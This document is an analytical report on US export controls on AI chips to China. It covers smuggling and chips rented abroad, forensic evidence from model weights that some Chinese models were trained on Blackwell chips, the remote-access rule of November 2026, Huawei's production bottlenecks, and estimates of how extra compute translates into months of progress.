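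The uncertainty comes partly from missing records. Import statistics show how many chips enter Malaysia but not who uses them, and data-centre companies rarely publish their customers' contracts. A customer may also pass the computing power on to someone else. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China uses this computing power unless data centres have to identify their customers.

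Even with complete records, analysts could disagree about what to count. A company that rents 40,000 chips for three months gets as much computing as one that rents 10,000 for a year, so a count on a single day can mislead. Some estimates might include data centres that Chinese companies own abroad, or chips that only serve their users outside China. Smuggling and renting can also overlap in the data. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies and is suspected of diverting chips to China, so an analyst who can't see inside its buildings might count the same GPU as smuggled, rented or both.

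### Traces of the hardware in published models

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a non-profit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published evidence that some leading Chinese models began training on chips their developers could not legally import. The group examined open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers. It generates them from a single starting number, called a seed, and divides the work among many parallel workers on the GPU. The number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. In DePue's simplified example, given in Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the first worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97 when there are 48 workers, but positions 1, 41 and 81 when there are 40. The same seed therefore produces a different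 arrangement on a different kind of chip.

Training changes most of these numbers but leaves a few unchanged. A model has a row of weights for every symbol it can read, and the row for a symbol that never occurs in the training data can stay as it was. The researchers searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the unchanged numbers. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 processing units, according to *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* in Tom's Hardware. The B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own central processors, have 152.

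Six models released since April 2026 match Blackwell layouts:

| Developer | Model | Matching chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | GB200 or GB300 |

The six Blackwell matches may represent only five separate training runs, because Moonshot built K3.1-Pro from K3. Earlier models from the same companies match Hopper. So do the newest models the group examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026). A Hopper match provides little evidence about the export controls, because the H800, H100 and H200 leave the same trace and China could legally buy two of them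 at different times.

The evidence of banned Nvidia Blackwell chips is strongest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. According to the Russian report *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), researchers ran the standard software on a real B300, which is a Blackwell chip, and reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit. An H100 reproduced none of them. For the older DeepSeek-V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. Chance seems extremely unlikely to explain these results.

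The only other explanation the researchers found involves AMD's MI300X, which normally runs 304 processing units. When they switched on only 148 or 152, it produced the same layouts as the Blackwell chips. They could rule this out for V4-Flash because AMD and Nvidia chips round some numbers differently. Of 377 surviving values where the two would differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. They couldn't rule it out this way for the other five models, but a developer would have had to disable half of every AMD chip for no obvious reason. AMD's chip is also under export controls, so importing it would not have been legal either.

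The match identifies the chip that created the starting values, but a developer could create them on one machine and train the model on another. The researchers therefore say the study "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, 2026). They also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. This makes the inference more convincing, because some of the 24 should have failed if developers often switched chips after the first step. However, developers with something to hide might behave differently from those who disclose their hardware, so the check is less reassuring about them.

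Outside confirmation is still limited. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he doesn't name them. Soha cites a 14 November analysis that found the public code covered only five sets of weights, excluding DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. It also found that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

It is also impossible to tell from the weights where a chip was or who owned it. A US official said that DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, according to Deccan Herald. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, alleged in July that Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand and had also acquired servers of its own. DeepSeek may have relied on smuggled chips and Moonshot partly on rented ones, but neither official published technical evidence. The difference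 matters for policy because a rule on foreign data centres wouldn't affect a cluster in Inner Mongolia.

Press accounts also give chip counts, which are much less reliable than the matches. DePue estimates that V4-Flash needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells for six to eight weeks, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500. The Russian report gives 3,000 for V4-Pro, 4,500 for K3 and about 12,000 for the five largest runs together. The researchers estimated these counts from each model's size and an assumed amount of training data, and say they are not confident in them. If 12,000 is roughly right, the chips provided about 29,000 H100e, or around 4% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. A small leak in the controls could then supply enough computing power for the final training runs of several leading models, although experiments and serving users take far more.

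The study helps with the causal question mainly by correcting the record of which chips Chinese developers had. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, before any licensed H200s had reached China, but it had probably used better chips than any licence allowed. Someone who compared V4's performance with legal chip sales would miss those chips and conclude that DeepSeek had improved with almost no new American hardware.

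### What the remote-access rule could reveal

The remote-access rule of November 2026 is the first direct attempt to reduce renting. It requires a licence when a supplier knows that a foreign data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. That is roughly 330 B200s or, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), about 750 H100s or H200s. If DePue's central estimate is right, a run like V4-Flash would use at least three times the threshold. Companies can't avoid the limit by spreading one job over several connected sites, because BIS adds the sites' computing power together.

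The rule also covers chips already abroad. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence (National Law Review, 2026). A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt from that provision if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on quantities, computing power and end users.

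These licence applications and reports could give the US government its first good count of rented computing power, but outsiders would see that count only if BIS published totals. Even a rough total would show whether the amount rented is closer to 700,000 H100e or several million, and so how much computing power the rule could take away.

Early reports suggest that Chinese companies will replace a substantial part of what they lose, but far from all of it. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and rentals in 2027 and may now move up to half of it to Chinese suppliers, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Alibaba and ByteDance are moving money too, but none of the three has decided how much. Chinese chipmakers can't meet the extra demand, and Reuters'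 sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China." He has an interest in discouraging the rule, but Tencent's lower spending plans fit his claim.

Grey-market chip prices could provide another measure. If prices inside China jump after February while demand for AI services grows at its usual rate, former renters are probably turning to smuggled chips. If prices barely move, either domestic chips have replaced the rented computing power or the rule has cut off little of it.

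The effect on models will be harder to isolate. Checking whether the four developers whose models match Blackwell slow down more than those whose models match Hopper would miss a rule that slowed both groups equally, and the Hopper group also rents abroad. Alibaba's planned overseas spending on Nvidia hardware is larger than Tencent's, although its latest open models match Hopper. Developers can also remove the traces now that the method is public, and DePue found no signature in the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

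Washington tightened other controls at almost the same time. The same rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, which could also reduce the supply of Chinese accelerators. Nvidia stopped its licensed H200 shipments a day after BIS released the rule, though these had been small enough that renting should account for more of any change. BIS may not enforce the rule strictly, since it will review licence applications case by case. WilmerHale's lawyers also doubt that the agency has legal authority for every part of the rule, because Congress never passed the bill that would have extended export controls to remote access. If BIS grants most of the licences or a court suspends the rule, little will change and the test will fail as it did with the H200.

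Existing data centres can seek licences until mid-February, and a large training run takes two or three months, after which the developer still has to refine the model before releasing it. Models whose training started under the full restrictions are therefore unlikely to be released in large enough numbers for this test before the second half of 2027.

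## Whether imports hold back China's own chips

Licensed Nvidia chips can replace smuggled and rented chips, but they can also replace Chinese-made ones. If they replace Chinese-made chips, the effect could outlast the imported chips, because when Huawei loses an order, it may also lose production experience and a customer who would have found faults in its software.

American supporters of chip sales count on imports to hold back China's own chips. Developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving them to another maker's chips takes a lot of engineering. While developers can buy Nvidia chips, they have little reason to switch, so Huawei sells less and its software improves slowly. A ban forces them to move their programs, and afterwards they have less reason to return to Nvidia. Jensen Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek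 optimised its models for Huawei's chips, as Feng reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang warns Huawei chips for DeepSeek AI models*.

Opponents reply that Chinese factories can't meet demand. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) argues that American sales would therefore add to China's computing power and replace almost none of its own production. The institute also expects Beijing to keep up demand for domestic chips through purchasing mandates and restrictions on foreign ones, regardless of US policy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire estimates that three million H200s would at least triple the computing power China could add domestically in a year. His colleague Zongyuan Zoe Liu doubts that the sales would create lasting dependence, because China "buys today to learn today,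 with the intention to build tomorrow".

### When an import displaces a Chinese chip

Suppose Chinese companies want 300,000 H100e this year and domestic makers can produce 100,000. Buyers prefer imports when they can get them. Domestic makers learn and expand by selling, so their capacity next year is 1.5 times what they sell this year.

| | Imports | Domestic sales | Total | Domestic capacity next year |
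|---|---|---|---|---|
| No imports | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Imports leave a shortage | 150,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Imports meet most of the demand | 250,000 | 50,000 | 300,000 | 75,000 |
| The state makes companies buy domestic chips first | 200,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 |

When imports leave a shortage, domestic makers still sell everything they can produce, so imports displace none of their sales. When imports meet most of the demand, China gains 200,000 H100e this year but starts the next with half the domestic capacity it would otherwise have had. If the United States then stopped the sales, domestic output would fall short by 75,000 H100e in the next year, 112,500 in the second and about 169,000 in the third. By the end of the third year, China would have lost more computing power than it gained. A state can avoid this loss by making companies buy domestic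 chips first.

The example leaves out prices and software. Even when every domestic chip sells, imports can lower the price, which leaves chipmakers less money to expand. Imports can also draw the best developers to Nvidia, leaving Huawei with less demanding customers. In a shortage, Huawei may still sell as many chips as before but learn less from its users about how to improve its software.

### What limits Chinese production

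Chip factories project patterns of light onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and China can't buy them. SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer patterns, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC will make Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, with a process that fits about 224 million.

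The foundry then cuts the wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and some of them don't work. If defects occur at random, the share that works falls exponentially with the die's area:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. In Epoch AI's example, a phone die of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, the yield would be about 18% for a die of 665 square millimetres, the size in Huawei's Ascend 910C, and about 35% for one of 400 square millimetres, the size in the newer Ascend 950. That probably explains why Huawei made the dies smaller. Real yields may differ, partly because designers can rescue some flawed dies by switching off the damaged part. Blablová and Rahman cite 2025 reports that put SMIC's yield below 50% and TSMC's at 90% for comparable processes.

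Memory is the tightest limit at present. In late 2024, shortly before American controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect, Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks, which held roughly 208 million gigabytes. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026 and estimates that Chinese-made memory will supply only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips that year. At 96 gigabytes each, those chips would contain about 23 million gigabytes, a ninth of the original stockpile.

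CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to fill the gap. CNews' *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that at most 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E, a recent generation of this memory, met specifications in October, compared with about 70% for the Korean market leader, SK hynix. CXMT still planned to start limited production within two months, because Chinese chip designers would accept inferior memory. Downing found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) that no Chinese maker was producing high-bandwidth memory in volume in late November. Huawei sells chips with what it calls its own memory but doesn't name the manufacturer. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei will disclose a design with twice the data-pin density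 of current Korean products, but the design will do little to relieve the shortage until a factory can make it with an acceptable yield.

Packaging joins the dies and memory in one unit. Chinese firms have decades of experience in packaging and can still import many of the tools. But Huawei plans to double performance in each of its next two chip generations with little gain from SMIC's manufacturing process, so it will need larger dies, more dies per package or both. Each packaging failure will then waste more silicon and more of the scarce memory.

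Software determines how much of a chip's speed developers can use. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, called CANN, is much less mature, and Huawei has sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their programs to it.

### How much Huawei makes

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output would be equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei. Half of Huawei's chips would be a version of the Ascend 950 that uses slower, more plentiful memory. These would provide around 380,000 of the 880,000 H100 equivalents, but they are less useful for training and for much of inference.

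With Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output would be much smaller. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei would have, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte:

73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

Huawei would therefore make about half a percent of Nvidia's output, or roughly 120,000 H100e. That about equals the total computing power of the licensed H200s that Nvidia appears to have sold to China this year. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to a factor of 11 by 2028, while Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to a factor of 9. Huawei would then make about a million H100e a year, eight times as much as in 2026 but still around 1% of Nvidia's output.

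How far imports displace Chinese chips depends on how Chinese supply compares with Chinese demand. Comparing China's output with Nvidia's worldwide sales is useful for judging China's global position, but it can mislead about displacement. An output of 880,000 H100e is small next to Nvidia's but large in China, where the total stock was probably only two or three times that size.

Early forecasts also put Chinese output too low. In December 2025 IFP expected China to make 1% to 2% as much computing power as the United States in 2026, after 1% to 4% in 2025. In January CNAS forecast that all Chinese factories together would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone is more than twice that, and would still exceed the CNAS forecast without the chips that use slower memory. Opponents of sales were right that supply was limited, but China had more ways around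 the limit than they assumed.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives more direct evidence, because Epoch AI can follow its construction in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site had 81,000 H100e after its third building began operating in August 2026. According to Epoch AI, that is 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025. Epoch AI projects 104,000 H100e by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. It assumes that about a quarter of the rack space stays empty, as is reportedly usual in the area. The empty racks could be due to a shortage of chips or of customers.

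### Which case held in each year

| Year | Chinese supply | Main limit on domestic sales | Likely displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Huawei sold $340 million of AI chips in the third quarter | Probably buyers, until October | Some output and learning |
| 2024 | About 200,000 Ascend 910B chips | Unclear | Possibly some |
| 2025 | About 800,000 Ascend chips | Mostly supply | Little |
| 2026 | About 1.5 million Ascend chips | Supply | Almost no output, some learning |

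Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H800 until October 2023, and Nvidia had held about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls. Blablová and Rahman calculate that Huawei's Ascend 910B delivered as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's H100, but its buyers also had to work with CANN, Huawei's own software platform, and with less memory bandwidth. Huawei's sales would also have been low if SMIC, which manufactures its chips, had been unable to make more, so the evidence that imports held Huawei back in 2023 is only suggestive.

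The 2024 figures are harder to interpret. About a million Nvidia GPUs reached China legally, five times Huawei's reported production. Yet Huawei had plenty of foreign parts available. TSMC reportedly made more than two million Ascend dies for companies that secretly passed them on to Huawei, and Huawei could still buy foreign memory. Huawei may have lacked customers because Nvidia's H20 was available, but it may also have been slow to assemble chips or have saved the parts for later.

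Huawei used many of those parts in 2025, when it made an estimated 800,000 chips, according to Epoch AI. H20 sales stopped in April and barely resumed. If more H20s had arrived, Huawei could have saved its memory for 2026, so imports might have delayed some production without reducing the two-year total much. By the fourth quarter, Huawei's AI chip revenue was $4.73 billion, nearly 14 times the 2023 figure, according to Futurum. Much of this growth relied on Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, and it began while Nvidia was still selling H20s in bulk. Supporters of sales could cite it as proof that blocking them helps Huawei, but it is weak evidence of how a purely Chinese supply chain would respond.

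The evidence for 2026 is much clearer. In September Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised prices by 20% to 50%, even on older models, according to CNews. Scarce memory had raised production costs, but the companies could hardly have passed on so much of the increase without enough buyers. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of the year, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000, according to IDC figures in Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). If Beijing had let in several hundred thousand more H200s, Huawei would very probably have sold just as many chips, though perhaps at lower prices.

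Smaller Chinese makers are growing even faster. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue rose 367% at MetaX and more than 1,700% at Moore Threads, and the state-run newspaper partly credits American controls. Both companies took in only about 1.5 billion yuan (roughly $210 million), and demand for computing power was rising quickly for reasons other than the controls. Some of their customers might have bought from Nvidia if they could have chosen freely, so imports could displace the weaker makers' sales more than Huawei's.

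Beijing's restrictions on imports weaken the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on foreign suppliers. Beijing can limit imports that threaten Chinese chipmakers, and it is most likely to allow those that fill a gap in domestic supply.

Imports could displace much more Chinese output once the memory shortage ends. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030. Huawei might have trouble selling that many, depending on how fast Chinese demand grows and whether American chips are still available. H200 sales in 2026 alone would have almost no effect on that competition except through the software.

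### Who trains on Chinese chips

Many Chinese companies run models on domestic chips, but far fewer have shown that they can train large ones on them.

| Developer | Known use of Chinese chips |
|---|---|
| iFlytek | Reportedly trained Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, entirely on them |
| Huawei | Trained Pangu Ultra on about 6,000 Ascend chips |
| Zhipu | Has disclosed the use of Ascend chips for training |
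| Meituan | Says it trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips |
| DeepSeek | Uses Ascend chips to run models and reportedly failed to train R2 on them |
| ByteDance and Tencent | Said in 2025 that they planned to run models on Huawei chips and train on Nvidia |

Developers don't always disclose which chips they use, so the table may miss some of them. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices Are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the platform and found that Zhipu was the only notable developer to report using Ascend chips. Zhipu still uses Nvidia chips too, since the newest Zhipu model that Unemployment Labs tested for hardware traces matched a Hopper chip.

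Meituan, a food-delivery company, makes the most ambitious claim. LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion weights but uses an average of only 48 billion for each token, or piece of text. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimate its training compute with a standard formula, which assumes six operations per active weight for each token of training data:

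6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10^25

Meituan said its chips had less memory than the H800, which rules out Huawei's newer models and suggests the Ascend 910B or something similar. If so, 50,000 of them would provide about 19,000 H100e and could finish the run in about 33 days. The claim is therefore plausible, but nobody outside Meituan has verified it, and the company hasn't disclosed how long the run took or how often chips failed. LongCat-2.0 performs well below the frontier, at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

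DeepSeek had a worse experience with Huawei. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. DeepSeek later optimised V4 for Ascend, and Reuters reported that it had used Ascend chips for part of the training. That could be consistent with the Blackwell traces in V4's weights, because DeepSeek may have done the compute-intensive first stage of training on Nvidia chips and some of the later refinement on Huawei's.

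This division of labour makes technical sense. Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Nvidia's GB300 runs models about three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT (the version with high-bandwidth memory), but trains them eight to ten times as fast. They calculate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days (range 33 to 146) for a final training run the size of Kimi K3's, while the same number of GB300s could in theory finish in about five. The final run might also use only a fifth of the whole project's computing power.

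These developers matter to Huawei because difficult training runs expose faults that ordinary use doesn't. Epoch AI thinks that export controls could start a cycle in which Chinese developers report problems, Huawei fixes them, and the better software attracts more developers. There are early signs of this cycle. DeepSeek has published tools for running calculations on the Ascend 950, and The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes plans for a one-gigawatt site, too large for Huawei to equip from existing stock. But the cycle has barely begun, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

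Customers outside the big AI companies have also been slow to switch. Reuters found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips, according to The Standard's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* (2026). The total includes buildings and plans that may never go ahead. Even so, four years of controls haven't ended the preference for Nvidia, so a moderate increase in sales would probably slow the development of Huawei's software less than Huang suggests.

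### What studies of denial have found

Economists have better evidence from other industries, though none of it matches the Chinese case closely. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), Réka Juhász studied French cotton spinning under the Napoleonic blockade. British goods still reached the continent, but by longer routes, which raised costs much more in northern France than in the south. She could therefore compare regions under the same government with different degrees of protection from British competition. Mechanised spinning grew more in the better-protected regions. They still had more of it decades after the blockade ended, and their industrial workers were also more productive.

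This is good evidence that temporary protection can permanently strengthen an industry, which is what supporters of chip sales fear will happen in China. However, it compares regions, so it doesn't show how much France gained as a whole, because some spinners might otherwise have set up in the south. French spinners could also get the machines they needed, despite a British ban on exporting them. By contrast, American controls protect Huawei from Nvidia but also deny its suppliers the best lithography machines and foreign memory. Juhász's result therefore applies best to software and chip design, where Chinese companies can expand if they get customers, and poorly to memory, where extra customers don't remove the shortage.

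Other studies examine the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies can't supply without a licence. The World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared listed Chinese firms with unlisted ones before and after listing, and found that the listed firms then produced fewer and weaker patents. The US government doesn't choose firms at random, so the comparison is reliable only if the listed firms would have developed like the unlisted ones had they not been listed. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) looked at whole fields of technology and found that separation from the United States was correlated with more Chinese patents but lower productivity in Chinese firms, which is consistent with China putting more effort into research and getting less from it.

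The Entity List mostly cuts firms off from inputs they need. A ban on Nvidia chips does that to DeepSeek, but for Huawei it removes a competitor. The patent results are therefore better evidence of the harm to Chinese AI developers than of the benefit to Chinese chipmakers. Huawei has experienced both effects, because it is on the list and its main rival faces export controls.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a New York Fed study by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024), finds that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in total market value when the US government restricted sales to their Chinese customers. Their profits and employment also fell. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers whom the controls didn't cover. This could give Chinese suppliers more new business than the controls alone would, but the study doesn't measure whether those suppliers improved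 as a result.

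## What extra computing power does for a developer

A developer can use the extra computing power from imported chips to train a larger model, run more experiments on how to train models, or generate more output from finished models.

### Training, experiments and inference

The best-known use of extra computing power is a larger training run. With more weights, more data or both, a model's errors fall fairly predictably. Multiplying the compute by a given factor tends to produce the same improvement each time, so progress by this route alone gets steadily more expensive.

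Yet developers spend only a small part of their research and development computing budget on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share for three companies.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share in final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
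| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs by dividing the estimated number of operations in each run by the realistic speed of a chip such as the H800, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by an hourly rental price of $1.50 to $3. MiniMax's share is high partly because of Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12% or somewhat more.

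The rest of the money pays for experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never release. A method that helps a small model can fail in a large one, so developers have to repeat promising experiments on larger models. Developers with few chips test fewer ideas, or test them on models too small to give convincing results.

A company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because it can copy what worked for others. MiniMax's figure fits that idea but Zhipu's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

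Inference can also make a model more capable. With more computing power, a model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, which lets it solve harder problems with the same weights. Developers also need inference for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. AI agents that do research need inference to write code and read results, and the experiments they start need more chips.

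The H100e is a poor measure of a chip's value for these uses, as it was for the H20. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. An H200 counts as one H100e, but its memory bandwidth is 40% higher than an H100's, so a shipment of H200s would help with inference more than its H100e total suggests.

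### Which use responds first

New chips should first help a developer serve users. A company can install a server with eight H200s, load a finished model and start answering requests without waiting for a large cluster. It can let the model reason for longer just as soon, so the model's test scores may rise before the company has trained anything new. Small experiments can follow within days or weeks. A new frontier model takes longest because the developer has to connect thousands of chips, train for months and then refine the result.

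Companies will probably use many of the chips to serve users, because demand is growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. ChinaTalk estimates that China needs at least 431,000 H100e for its present inference, and that global token use has grown about fivefold a year. If Chinese use grew at that rate, companies would need another 1.7 million H100e within a year, nearly three times the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. But companies could raise prices or limit use instead, and Beijing has wanted imported chips to go to training.

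OpenAI's choices suggest that a leading developer keeps a large share of its computing power for research even when demand is strong. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. If Chinese buyers split 600,000 H200s evenly, about 300,000 would go to R&D.

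### How much computing power China has

The effect of a chip shipment depends on how much computing power China already has. Published estimates range from the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips to nearly 3 million, mostly because they count different things.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest estimate, that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million of about 20 million H100 equivalents. The estimate covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought, but not smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. Epoch AI later used customs records and data on domestic production instead, and found that about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

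ChinaTalk counted more kinds of supply than Epoch AI and estimated about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A companion article gives the same estimate as 2.7 million. Adding up ChinaTalk's categories one at a time explains most of its disagreement with Epoch AI.

| Category | H100e | Running total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 460,000 | 2% |
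| Huawei chips | 700,000 | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Other Chinese chips | 200,000 | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 2.84 million | 14% |

The running total is close to Epoch AI's 5% once Huawei chips are included. Adding smuggled chips brings it close to Epoch AI's 10%, but that match may be partly luck, because the customs-based share covers a different period and it isn't clear how many smuggled chips customs records include. Rented chips account for most of the remaining difference, and ChinaTalk is least confident in the figure for those.

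Official Chinese figures are nearer the low end. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a figure from a Chinese industry conference of 788 exaflops of 16-bit arithmetic for national capacity in June 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, and 788 exaflops is the combined peak speed of about 800,000 H100s.

ChinaTalk also tried to work out the total from what Chinese companies do with their chips. It estimated that inference would keep 237,000 H100e running continuously. Enterprise customers account for about 50,000 of these, while some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000. Since chips serving users are busy perhaps 55% of the time, the inference work requires 431,000 H100e. Training and research need about 298 million chip-hours a year, and a training cluster that runs for four months at 80% utilisation provides 2,336 hours per chip, which gives another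 128,000 H100e. ChinaTalk then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are at work at any moment:

(431,000 + 128,000) / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The result is almost the same as the supply count but gives it little independent support. Using 10% instead of 20% raises the total to 5.6 million, while using 30% lowers it to 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to count idle time twice, since the 431,000 already includes chips waiting for requests. Dividing only the work under way by 20% would give about 1.4 million.

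Two million H100e is a reasonable estimate of the chips inside China. It is consistent with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e in smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates to be about a third of the total.

Only part of that stock belongs to developers of frontier models. Much of it is used to recommend videos and products, analyse surveillance footage or serve ordinary businesses. Frontier developers elsewhere also use only part of the available computing power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100e, nearly as much as all the chips in China.

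### From chips to months

A rough formula converts additional chips into months of progress. It assumes that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

C = a + b × ln(E)

C is a capability score, E is effective compute, and a and b are constants. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the score rises by b × ln(g) a year. If new chips multiply a developer's compute by R, the score rises by a further b × ln(R). Dividing that jump by the yearly rise gives the gain in years. The constant b cancels, so the formula works without knowing how many points a doubling of compute is worth:

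months gained = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

Suppose Beijing released the reported 600,000 H200s and none of them replaced other chips. A stock of 2 million H100e would grow to 2.6 million, so R would be 1.3. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the gain is 12 × 0.262 / 2.71, or about 1.2 months. If it grows threefold, the gain is 12 × 0.262 / 1.10, or about 2.9 months. If half the chips replaced others, R would fall to 1.15 and the gain would be slightly more than half as large.

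| Chips added to 2 million H100e | R | Months gained if g = 15 | Months gained if g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 H200s, roughly the 2026 deliveries | 1.06 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 600,000 H200s, half displacing others | 1.15 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
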